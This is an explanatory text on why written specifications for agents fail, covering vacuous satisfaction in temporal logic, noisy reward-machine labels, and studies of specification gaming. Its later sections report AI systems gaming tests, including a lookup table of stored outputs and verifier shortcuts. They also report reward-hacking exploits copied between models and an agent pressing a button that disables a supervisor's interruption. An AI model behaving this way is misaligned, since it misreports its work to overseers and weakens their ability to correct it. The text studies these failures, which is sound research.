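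The proof concerns the worst case and does not show that agents will fail in a typical building, where the relevant events may be reasonably frequent. Yang and colleagues list several ways to recover some guarantee, most of which require more information or choices from the designer. For example, the designer can state the smallest transition probability in the environment, if they know it, or accept whatever guarantee, if any, the algorithm can give after a fixed amount of experience.

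The designer can also change the meaning of the operators. In the logic that Littman and colleagues propose, "eventually" and "always" have a fixed chance of expiring at each step, and an agent can learn to satisfy such formulas approximately in finite time. But if "eventually" expires with probability 0.1 per step, each extra step makes a delivery less likely to count, just as a discount factor of 0.9 would make it worth less. The coffee robot would again risk breaking the vase to save two steps.

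A fixed deadline has no such gradual effect, but the designer has to choose it well. Suppose the coffee formula requires delivery within 8 steps without touching the vase. The 10-step route is too slow and the 6-step route breaks the vase, so no policy can satisfy the formula. All policies therefore score zero, including those that break the vase.

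## Formulas satisfied without the intended behaviour

An agent may satisfy a formula in every training run and still not do what the designer had in mind, even though the formula correctly expresses something the designer wanted. This problem is harder to spot than a formula that no policy can satisfy, which the designer soon notices because every run fails.

### Clauses that never apply

Many specifications require one event to follow another. In temporal logic, the clause

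G (act → F reset)

means that whenever *act* happens, *reset* must happen then or later. The arrow is ordinary logical implication, which counts as true whenever its first half is false. An agent that never triggers *act* therefore satisfies the clause without resetting anything. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

Designers sometimes want a robot to satisfy a clause by never triggering it. If the coffee robot must mop the floor whenever it spills coffee, the best robot never spills any. But suppose the robot must deliver coffee whenever someone orders it, and can receive orders only at the front desk. A robot that stays away from the desk satisfies this clause and brings nobody coffee, so its policy is in the specification gap. The two clauses have the same logical form, so a reader must know their purpose to tell which one allows unwanted behaviour.

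Even when vacuous satisfaction does no harm, it gives the designer no evidence that the agent can do what the formula requires. A robot that is required to mop up its spills but never spilled anything in training may not have learned to mop, and the designer will find out only when it works somewhere with a slippery floor and spills something.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, developed a test for vacuous satisfaction and tried it on FrozenLake, a standard small environment in which an agent crosses a frozen grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The formula was

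F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

Two eight-move routes satisfy it. One crosses a square labelled *act* and later a square labelled *reset*, while the other avoids *act*. To find out whether the reset requirement mattered, imagine that *reset* can never happen. The last clause then amounts to a ban on *act*:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act

The route that avoids *act* also satisfies this stricter formula, so its success did not depend on the reset requirement. The route through *act* fails it. A policy's vacuity is the share of its successful runs that would still succeed if *reset* were impossible.

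Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. The first was the task's own reward, which ignored the formula. The second gave reward only at the end of an episode, if the run had satisfied the formula. The third added potential-based shaping to the second. One agent failed to satisfy the formula, and the others did equally well at the task.

To compare the rewards, Bacchiani took each agent's vacuity and subtracted the average vacuity of the other agents that performed equally well. With the end-of-episode reward, the average difference was +0.237 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.145 to 0.325), so these agents left the reset clause unused more often than comparable agents did. The average difference was −0.165 (−0.270 to −0.060) with shaping and −0.073 with the task's own reward, where the interval included zero.

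This version of FrozenLake is deterministic, so an agent that always takes the same route has a vacuity of either 0 or 1. The averages then correspond to 44 of 50 agents avoiding *act* with the end-of-episode reward, 24 of 50 with shaping, and 28 of 49 with the task's own reward. Even with shaping, about half of the agents never reset anything.

All three rewards score the two routes equally, so the differences come from how the learning algorithm happened to choose between them. A designer who needed the reset could not rely on any of the three rewards. The result comes from one formula on one small grid, although Bacchiani also checked it with larger and smaller rewards, a second learning algorithm and other training settings.

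In a taxi task, the formula required the agent to visit a maintenance point after any maintenance warning. Bacchiani trained five agents with each reward, and all of them avoided the situation that triggers the warning. They delivered the passenger and satisfied the formula without ever triggering the maintenance requirement.

Another experiment used the office grid, with a formula that required coffee and mail and banned stepping on decorations. Agents trained with any of the three rewards avoided the decorations, even when the reward ignored the formula, because the map had a route around them that took no extra steps. A designer who watched only the agents trained on the formula might have concluded that the ban kept them off the decorations. On a map where the shortest route crosses a decoration, an agent trained without the ban could step on it.

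The vacuity score needs interpretation because an unused part of a formula is not always a fault. In a second office task, the formula allowed the agent to collect coffee and mail in either order, so any agent that settled on one order left the other half of the formula unused. Each half was unused in roughly half of the policies. The test can also identify clauses that matter. For a simulated water tank, the formula required the controller to stay in a new mode for a while after each switch, and the agents trained on the formula used that clause.

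### Removing a clause and training again

A clause can matter to a finished policy's success without having influenced training. Weakening the clause, training again and comparing the two policies rarely shows whether the clause influenced training.

To weaken the reset clause, replace *reset* with "true", so that every *act* counts as followed by a reset. The clause then holds in every run and drops out, which leaves

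F goal ∧ G ¬hole

Both FrozenLake routes satisfy this formula and the original one. If an agent takes one route after the first training run and the other after the second, it may simply have chosen differently between equally good policies. Bacchiani proves more generally that if every run that satisfies the stronger formula also satisfies the weaker one, any policy that always satisfies the stronger formula is optimal for both. This holds for both the end-of-episode reward and its shaped version.

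The edit may also fail to isolate one part of the formula. Replacing *act* with "false" and replacing *reset* with "true" both remove the reset clause. Since both edits give the same formula, retraining on it cannot show which part mattered.

To see how common such problems are, Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications: 149 temporal-logic formulas and 24 reward-machine tasks. They contained 4,526 places where a part could be weakened. In 3,482 of these, the edit conflicted with an edit elsewhere. In 1,297, every successful run needed the part. Some places had both problems. Only 631 places (14 per cent) passed the checks, and even there the theorem about shared optimal policies may apply.

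The audit shows only that weakening a clause and retraining is rarely a valid test of whether the clause influenced training. It does not show that the published specifications are wrong, because Bacchiani trained no agents on them and did not look for agents that had exploited them.

A valid test needs two objectives that no single policy can satisfy. In another FrozenLake experiment, one formula required the agent to visit *act* and another forbade it. Bacchiani trained 50 agents on each formula. Every agent learned to satisfy its formula, and the two groups clearly differed in the squares they visited. Formulas can therefore shape what an agent learns, although switching from requiring an event to forbidding it is a much bigger change than adding one conditional clause.

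### Making an assumption false

The same weakness in implication causes trouble in reactive synthesis, a method in which a program builds a controller directly from a formula instead of training it by trial and error. No controller can guarantee much in an environment that may do anything at all. Engineers therefore usually write the formula as

assumptions → guarantees

A controller can satisfy a formula of the form "assumptions imply guarantees" either by providing the guarantees or by making one of the assumptions false. Both solutions are correct, and nothing in the formula makes the synthesis program choose the useful one.

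Suppose the coffee robot has to deliver coffee on condition that the corridor stays clear:

G clear → F delivered

If the robot pushes a chair into the corridor, the corridor is no longer clear, so the implication is true and the robot can stop. Training by trial and error could make this worse. Suppose the robot drops the cup 2 times in 100 when it tries to deliver in a clear corridor, while pushing the chair always works. An agent that maximises its chance of satisfying the formula will then block the corridor.

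If the first half of an implication is a fact about the environment, such as the damping in the zoo's turnstile, a controller that can make that fact false can satisfy the formula without doing what the second half requires. The turnstile software could not do this because it had no way to wear out the damping.

The designer could require both a clear corridor and a delivery, but then the robot fails whenever someone leaves a chair in the way. A ban on moving furniture would stop the robot from blocking the corridor with furniture, but not from obstructing it in other ways. The most reliable choice is to assume only conditions the robot cannot affect, but the designer must then know everything it can affect.

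Bacchiani's test would detect the blocked corridor. The run with the chair would satisfy the formula even if delivery were impossible, so the delivery requirement did not affect whether the run satisfied it. But the test would give the same result if a colleague had left the chair there. To distinguish these cases, the designer needs a symbol for who moved the chair.

### Missing and mistaken labels

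A formula cannot rule out breaking a vase if it has no symbol for the vase, and the detector can report the symbols it does have incorrectly. If the detector reports *coffee* at a water dispenser, and the dispenser is closer than the coffee machine, the policy with the highest return delivers water, even if the reward machine is exactly as the designer intended.

The effect of a detector's errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. In the reward machine for the coffee task, breaking the vase ends the episode without reward. Suppose the detector misses a broken vase with probability m and never gives a false alarm. At a discount factor of 0.9, the 6-step route over the vase has an expected return of 0.590m, compared with 0.387 for the careful route, so the robot takes the careful route unless m is above 0.656. A detector that misses one broken vase in a hundred at random does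 not change the best policy. If a detector with the same overall accuracy of 99 per cent misses every broken glass vase and no others, m is 1 for glass vases, and the robot will go over them every time.

Accuracy figures are also misleading for rare events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an office with 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor signals 99 per cent of the time on a square with a machine, and gives no signal 99 per cent of the time on a square without one. If the robot visited every square once, the sensor would give on average 1.98 correct signals on the two coffee squares and 1.06 false ones on the other 106, so only 65 per cent of its signals would be correct. For an equally accurate sensor that detects the single office square, only 48 per cent would be.

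A single wrong label can make the task impossible to express. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that receive correct rewards but must infer the reward machine from unreliable labels. One example is a grid with two rows of five squares. The coffee is on the second square of the top row, and the office is on the fourth square of the bottom row. The second and third squares of the bottom row contain real obstacles. The agent earns a reward for bringing coffee to the office without touching an obstacle.

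Now suppose the sensors also report an obstacle on the fourth square of the top row, where there is none. An agent that walks along the top row to that square and then steps down to the office gets the reward. An agent that steps down one column earlier hits a real obstacle and gets no reward. After the starting square, both routes produce the labels *coffee*, nothing, *obstacle*, *office*. An automaton that receives only these labels must give both routes the same reward, so no reward machine can reproduce the actual rewards.

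Other errors have no effect. Verginis and colleagues point out that if the task is to bring either coffee or water, a sensor that mistakes water for coffee leaves every reward unchanged. The harm from a wrong label therefore depends on the task as well as the sensor.

In their remedy, the agent keeps a probability for every label on every square and revises it after each observation. When the probabilities have changed enough, the agent discards its reward machine and infers a new one. Verginis and colleagues tested this on 75 house plans, with the task of visiting a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. With each of four sensor models, the agents inferred a reward machine in all 75 houses. Agents that kept their random initial labels succeeded in 63, and the team abandoned the other 12 because the inference took unreasonably long. In a harder task that also involved rooms to avoid, agents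 that did not revise their labels never inferred one.

In another of their experiments, a sensor that was always wrong was as useful as a perfect one, because the agent knew this and could reverse every reading. The agent could not have coped with a sensor whose signals are equally likely whether or not the event has occurred. The simulated sensors also erred exactly as often as the agent assumed. Verginis and colleagues left sensors with unexpected error rates, such as the detector that fails on glass, to future work.

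### Reward machines that tolerate noise

The method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* also learns the reward machine, but without determining which labels are true. The agent keeps a probability for each state the machine might be in, such as a 65 per cent chance that the agent already has coffee. The method favours a simple machine that explains most of the runs over a complicated one that explains every sensor error.

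On two office tasks, fetching coffee and fetching both coffee and mail, these agents did about as well as agents with a correct hand-written machine, even when only 80 per cent of the sensors' detections were right. An older method that treated every label as correct did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

When detections were correct 80 per cent of the time, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but they did worse with four and much worse with five. If detection errors are independent, three detections in a row are all correct in 51 per cent of attempts and five in only 33 per cent, so the agent sees few examples of a long task without detection errors.

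When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machines did better than a correct hand-written one. At every step, the hand-written machine had a small chance of registering a completed delivery before the robot had any coffee. Over a long episode these chances added up, and the episode could end early. They added up more slowly in the learned machines.

The experimenters also replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. They measured the classifiers with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed events and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The coffee detector averaged 0.94. The detector for decorations, which a clause protecting the vase would need, averaged 0.59, the lowest of the eight. Agents using these labels fell short of full performance even when they had the correct reward machine.

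A simpler approach than tracking probabilities is to treat an event as real whenever its probability exceeds a threshold, but the designer must then choose the threshold. With detections that were right 80 per cent of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event and the agents learned nothing. Tracking probabilities avoids this choice, but it can make the robot more confident without new information. If the robot waits on a square with a 65 per cent coffee signal, its estimate that it has coffee rises to 88 and then 96 per cent. Training reward depends on such estimates, so an agent could in principle earn some by waiting on a square that might be the office. The experiments showed little practical effect.

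The method also assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode ended in success, for example because a person checks. If that person misses the vase, neither the rewards nor the learned machine will reflect it.

### Learning the symbols as well

A program might also learn the labels, since hand-written ones cause so much trouble. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) motivate their method by noting that writing a reward machine by hand takes a lot of work and invites errors that lead to unintended behaviour. Their program uses neither rewards nor labels. It takes the behaviour of an agent that already performs the task well and finds cases where the agent acts differently in the same place. If a robot outside the office sometimes goes in and sometimes turns back, something in its history must explain the difference, so the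 two histories must lead to different states of the machine.

Shehab and colleagues prove that such comparisons gain nothing from histories longer than the number of environment states multiplied by the square of the largest number of machine states allowed. For a building of 100 squares and a machine with at most three states, that is 900 steps. Even with all histories up to that length, several different machines may explain the same behaviour, and the data are not enough to tell which one the designer had in mind.

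*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) instead learns both the labels and the automaton from the agent's rewards and either its position or a picture of the grid. These agents generally did better than agents with a standard neural network memory, especially on tasks that included things to avoid. The experiments still gave the program the correct number of symbols (five), which Dewidar and Umili call unrealistic for many real tasks.

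Neither method can learn a distinction that is missing from its data. A program that learns from rewards gains nothing from a vase symbol if breaking the vase never changes the reward. A program that learns from an expert's behaviour may do better if the recordings show the expert avoiding vases.

A learned reward machine can also leave out something the designer considers essential. In another example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the robot can reach the office only after passing the coffee machine. Every successful run therefore includes coffee, so the simplest reward machine that fits the runs rewards reaching the office and omits coffee. That reward machine is correct for this building, but in a building with a direct route to the office, it would reward the robot for arriving without coffee.

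### How well people understand formulas

A designer who writes the symbols and the formula by hand has to understand what the formula means. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies this understanding. The work began after two of the researchers attended a talk on temporal logic in robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed it.

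The study had four rounds of questions over two years. The first two involved 90 and 57 students on an applied logic course. The third involved 29 researchers, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. In the last, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped separate slips from real misunderstandings. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. In all but the first round, they also judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula.

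Greenman and colleagues found errors in all three kinds of question, and students and researchers made similar errors. Translating from English into logic caused the most errors, and designers do this when they write a specification. The students all came from one course at one university, so error rates may differ elsewhere. However, the formulas were short, and a real specification would give people more opportunities to make mistakes.

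In one question, participants saw a panel of coloured lights and had to decide whether a sequence satisfied the formula "Red". The red light was off at the first step and came on later. The sequence did not satisfy the formula, because a symbol without an operator refers only to the first step. A designer can easily overlook this and write ¬vase to mean "never break the vase", which only forbids breaking it at the first step.

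English sentences can also have more than one translation. Suppose a designer wants the following rule for the coffee robot: if it ever enters the laboratory, the lid must always be on the cup. This could mean either

F lab → G lid

or

G (lab → G lid)

Under the first formula, a robot that enters the laboratory at any point must have had the lid on from the beginning, which leaves it no chance to fill the cup. This might make an agent avoid the laboratory altogether. The second formula requires the lid to be on only from the moment the robot enters.

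Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can judge a finished specification. They used signal temporal logic, a related language for quantities that change over time, and a game of capture the flag on a grid. The 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, had to decide whether a set of constraints would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task, which is very close to deciding whether the specification has a gap.

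Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their accuracy depended on their familiarity with formal methods, their level of education, and whether the specification was valid. Siu and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the common belief that people can readily interpret formal specifications when checking a system. They recommend better presentation of specifications and better training, and want researchers to test both before making such claims again.

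The two studies weaken the argument that formulas are safer because people can read them. They do not show that a designer would do better with a weighted sum, because neither compared formulas with numerical rewards. Experts make serious mistakes with numerical rewards too, as the Hungry Thirsty experiment showed.

### What a program can check

The stronger argument for formulas is that a program can check them. Given the two versions of the lid rule, a program can search for a sequence of events that satisfies one and violates the other, or prove that none exists. It might find a run in which the robot fills the cup at step 1, puts the lid on at step 2 and enters the laboratory at step 3. A designer who would struggle to compare the formulas can easily say whether that run is acceptable. A program can also check before training whether two clauses contradict each other, or whether one adds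 nothing to another.

Bacchiani's vacuity test is a check of the same kind. It needs only a recorded run and two formulas, and it gives a definite answer for each run. With a weighted sum, deleting a term and recalculating the return of a recorded run does not show whether the run counts as a success, or whether the term was needed for that success. That depends on the other weights, the discount factor and the alternatives open to the agent.

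Formulas can also expose a conflict with an existing reward. In one of Bacchiani's environments, a supervisor can interrupt the agent, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. Agents trained on the task's own reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. The formula required the agent to reach the goal and never press the button, and agents trained on it never pressed it. They satisfied the formula in only half of their episodes, the highest rate any policy could achieve. A designer looking at the task reward alone would have preferred the agents that pressed the button. The formula exposed this conflict because its designer had thought to include a symbol for the button and a clause against pressing it.

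The clearest results also come from small environments. Bacchiani could calculate exactly how often each policy satisfied the formula, and whether an equally successful policy could have used the clause. For a larger system, such as a robot in a real building, a program would have to estimate both from sampled runs, and could easily miss a rare trigger. If the event in a conditional clause occurs in one run out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

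## When hand-written specifications fail: recorded cases and measured rates

The coffee robot example shows how a written specification can fail, but not how often real ones do. Evidence on that comes from catalogues of individual cases and from experiments that count how often language models pass a test without doing the task it is meant to check.

### The catalogues

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, started the best-known catalogue of specification gaming in April 2018 by combining several existing lists into one spreadsheet of 30 cases. Anyone can submit a case through an online form. Krakovna edits the descriptions and keeps only cases that fit the definition of specification gaming, which excludes behaviour that is merely clumsy or surprising. The catalogue had about 60 cases in 2020, according to Krakovna and colleagues, and over 70 according to AI Impacts' undated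 *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*.

The list covers more than hand-written rewards in reinforcement learning. One copy has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. About 25 of them come from evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs or simulated bodies by selection, and at least six involve a reward that a program learned from people or pictures. Many entries cite published papers, but others rest on a tweet, a bug report or a comment on a news site.

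These cases from the list are grouped by what the specification left out:

| Left out | What earned a good score | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| A condition for completing the task | A sorting program's output is in sorted order | A program-repair algorithm made it output an empty list |
| A condition for completing the task | The block that started nearest the ground rises high, as a measure of jumping | Simulated creatures grew a long pole and flipped over |
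| A limit on means | A block reaches a target position on a table | A robot arm moved the table |
| An assumption about the world | A robot vacuum cleaner moves fast without triggering its bumper sensors | It drove backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back |
| An assumption about the world | A simulated aircraft lands with little force | The controller produced forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero |
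| A relative cost | Simulated animals get enough energy to survive, and giving birth costs none | One species lived largely by eating its offspring |

The table has no row for omitted side effects because hardly any entry on the list resembles the vase example. The list's definition covers only cases where the intended outcome was not achieved, and a robot that breaks a vase while delivering coffee appears to have succeeded. Someone also has to notice the damage and think it worth reporting. The list therefore covers side effects least well, because they are the hardest kind of gap to see.

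The list also has no denominator, so it can prove that a type of failure occurs but can't show how common that type is. Nobody submits rewards that worked or records how many rewards people wrote in the same years. Krakovna has said that the list caught on partly because it is fun to read, which suggests that contributors prefer striking cases to dull ones.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) improved the sourcing in *AI Finds A Way*, which collects 26 anecdotes about work by more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from papers and interviews, with some details checked with the people concerned. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave and concentrates on surprises that came up during other research. It separates flawed rewards from environments that allowed things the developers had thought impossible.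 It also includes successes, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, but only surprising ones, so the selection problem remains.

### Tests that serve as rewards

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer and computes the reward. For programming tasks, the program is usually a set of tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers build such tasks from public code. They take a reported bug and its known fix, restore the code to its state before the fix, and reward the model if its own repair passes hidden tests that the old code fails. Passing the tests stands in for a correct repair, so the specification omits anything the tests don't check.

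*Terminal Wrench* (2026) comes closest to counting how many such specifications have a gap. The experimenters told agents to look for ways to pass the checking programs of 1,860 tasks without solving the tasks as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts they had 395 suspect tasks, and further attempts, with some checking by hand, confirmed 331 of them, or 18 per cent of the original tasks. The true share is probably higher, because agents can miss loopholes. In most of the recorded exploits, the submitted program passed the tests but contained no real logic.

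The 18 per cent describes the tests. The agents were instructed to look for loopholes, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent would exploit one unprompted.

### How often models game a task in use

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured what models do when nobody asks them to cheat. They built eight settings in which an unintended action scores well. In the data-entry setting, a model has to complete several tasks described in text files, but one file is empty, and the prompt describes a loose check for a correctly formatted answer. The model counts as gaming the specification if it makes up an answer and does not mention the empty file. In two programming settings, one test requires a wrong output, so only an incorrect program can pass every test.

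The other five settings involve no programming. In one, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter, and the valid sales fall short of its quota. In another, it answers customers and should end each conversation with a link for rating its performance. The experimenters calculated the gaming rate in this setting by taking how often the model withheld the link from hostile customers and subtracting how often it withheld it from friendly ones. A model that left out the link in 30 per cent of hostile conversations and 10 per cent of friendly ones would have a gaming rate of 20 per cent. The subtraction corrects for links the model omits by accident.

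Every leading model in the tests gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 ones, so the ranking now matters less than the comparisons between versions of a model.

In each of four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks more than the earlier version, by 32 to 170 per cent. The increase averaged 43 per cent in settings without programming and 301 per cent in settings with it. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to game it.

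Relative increases like these depend heavily on the test. From DeepSeek's V3 to its reasoning model R1, the increase was 56 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites another benchmark, for tool use, on which V3 exploited 0.6 per cent of opportunities. R1-Zero, another model trained from V3 by reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9 per cent, about 23 times as many. The rate rose in both comparisons, but neither figure can be used to predict the rate on a third set of tasks.

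More reasoning effort raised the rate of gaming slightly. All six models tested gamed more at high effort than at low effort overall, although the margins of error overlapped for three of them. In at least one setting, each model gamed less at high effort than at low effort. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner also tested two changes to the prompt. The first gave the model an alternative to gaming, such as skipping a task it could not do. This cut gaming in the data-entry setting to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7 per cent, but it helped less in the programming settings. The second told the model not to use the particular exploit, which brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but had a smaller effect on programming. Writing the second prompt requires knowing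 the loophole in advance, so it is likely to help less in practice.

Some of the settings are open to dispute. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt states that a certain wrong answer will get the most points, and a model might reasonably take that as a hint about what the user wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that they may have missed some ambiguities, but argue that the intended behaviour can't have been very hard to work out, because in most settings at least one model had a low rate.

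### Long programming tasks

In these settings a reader can usually tell whether a model gamed the task, but that is harder with a program of 50,000 lines. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written description, a set of visible tests that the agent can run any number of times, and a set of hidden tests.

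The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query. The written description already requires such combinations, so a program that followed it would pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference:

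Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The experiments covered three coding agents with several underlying models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the agents ended up passing almost every visible test, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Among the worst tenth of runs, Δ grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. However, size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Some small tasks were difficult, and some large ones split easily into parts.

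In the most blatant case, the agent was supposed to write a compiler but stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

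Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference as reward hacking, though they say the database agent was not hacking deliberately. A less capable programmer trying to do the job properly would also produce a large Δ. Krakovna told AI Impacts that, with language models, telling specification gaming from a failure of capability is a judgement call. Δ reliably measures how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not how often agents exploit tests on purpose.

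### A checker that accepts lists

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, separate the two more cleanly. Their tasks describe a set of trains, some heading east and some west, and the cars that each train pulls. A model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple checker checks whether the rule gives the right directions for the trains in the task, so it also accepts an answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name.

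To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car and check the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names no longer matches anything. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the simple check but fails the second one.

The models attempted 1,000 tasks each, in four levels of difficulty. The last column covers the hardest 250 tasks and counts only real rules:

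| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest tasks solved properly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 2% |

Eight other models, which had not been through this kind of training as far as the researchers could tell, took no shortcuts. Several of these solved fewer than 3 per cent of the hardest tasks, so inability alone does not produce the behaviour. Olmo 3 also took none, although its developers had trained it with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3.1, which had a longer run of the same training, took 13. GPT-5 nano took nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, and Helff and colleagues had to presume how developers had trained the closed models.

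Their training experiment is better evidence of cause, because the two runs differed only in which checker supplied the reward. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, rewarding one with the simple checker and the other with the checker that renames the trains. For about 250 steps, the first copy scored about equally well under both checkers. Its score from the simple checker then kept climbing while its score from the renaming checker levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points, out of a maximum reward of 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run of each kind, on one family of puzzles.

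### Learned in training, or first seen in use

A trained model that games a task may be repeating behavior that was rewarded in training, or it may be finding the loophole for the first time. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no access to how the leading models were trained. In Helff and colleagues' paired runs, a model learned to game during training.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on competition programming problems. The test program had three known weaknesses, each of which let a submission interfere with the testing and get an unearned pass. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the weaknesses. In another, the models had only read documents about the testing software before the training began. All four models learned to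 exploit the weaknesses in both versions.

Hu and colleagues also found gaming in models that had never trained on the flawed tests. They showed these models ten programs written by one of the trained models, all of which had passed the flawed tests on different problems, and asked for a solution to a new problem. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the exploit in 85 per cent of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. The models with low rates may have identified the exploit and avoided it, or may have failed to work it out.

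A search can select for the visible score as training does, but without changing the model. The search in *SpecBench* did this when it kept the table of stored answers and dropped the real compiler. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports similar behaviour from a system in which agents propose solutions to research problems and a program scores them. Across fourteen problems, the agents gamed lenient scoring programs four times, usually in the first round of proposals.

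All of these rates depend on what the researchers count. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses one detector for the finished program and another for the agent's actions, and the two can disagree. If an agent weakens a test and then solves the problem anyway, its actions count as gaming, but its program looks fine. Merely reading the tests does not count. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends stating, with any published rate, whether the agent could see the tests, how many independent runs there were, who decided what counted, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), for example, cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 gamed 30 per cent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, a figure that is hard to compare with any other without those details.

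### Five candidate conditions for failure

People tend to attribute these cases to one of five conditions, but the catalogues and measurements support some of these conditions better than others.

The best-supported explanation for these failures is that the reward goes to a stand-in for the outcome. In one case bumper signals stood in for collisions, and in another correct directions stood in for a correct rule. The evidence includes anecdotes, experiments, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards. Helff and colleagues made gaming appear and disappear by changing only the stand-in. But a stand-in often works well enough. GPT-5 took a shortcut in only 4 of 1,000 tasks under the lenient checker, and agents looking for exploits found no confirmed ones in 82 per cent of the *Terminal Wrench* tasks.

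When an agent can collect a reward repeatedly, it can sometimes earn more by doing so than by completing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem identifies the form of shaping that avoids this problem. About eight of the 62 catalogue entries involve repeatable rewards, including the CoastRunners boat, a football robot that vibrated against the ball because each touch earned reward, and a game-playing agent that stayed on the first floor and killed the same enemy repeatedly. Experts in a controlled study by Booth and colleagues made a similar mistake. Agents can also exploit rewards that aren't repeatable, as the language models did when they gamed tests that usually give a reward only once, when the program passes.

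About 18 of the 62 entries involve exploiting a bug in a simulator or game, so the environment differed from the one the designer had in mind. In the best controlled evidence, again from Booth and colleagues, some experts wrote rewards that worked in one layout of food and water but failed in another. The evidence for language models is closer to anecdote. *Coding or Cheating?* points out that developers usually make a programming task by copying a whole repository and reverting it to an earlier state, so an agent may be able to recover the known fix from the copy instead of working one out. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately put an empty file and a wrong test in their settings, but did not report how the same models behaved with the file filled in and the test corrected.

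Specifications can fail when the optimiser is stronger than those used in testing, but the evidence differs for more optimisation and more general ability. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, and Pan and colleagues' experiments supported this for some flawed rewards. In the newer studies, more optimisation against a flawed score usually made things worse, as with longer training for Olmo and higher effort for GPT-5 mini. More general ability often had the opposite effect. GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than GPT-5 nano, and in *SpecBench* models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam had smaller differences between visible and hidden results. A model that can do the task properly has less to gain from a loophole. *EvalSafetyGap* draws no conclusion about a general effect of model size from the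 published rates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports the claim that stronger optimisers make specifications fail, but only where what the reward omits competes with what it includes.

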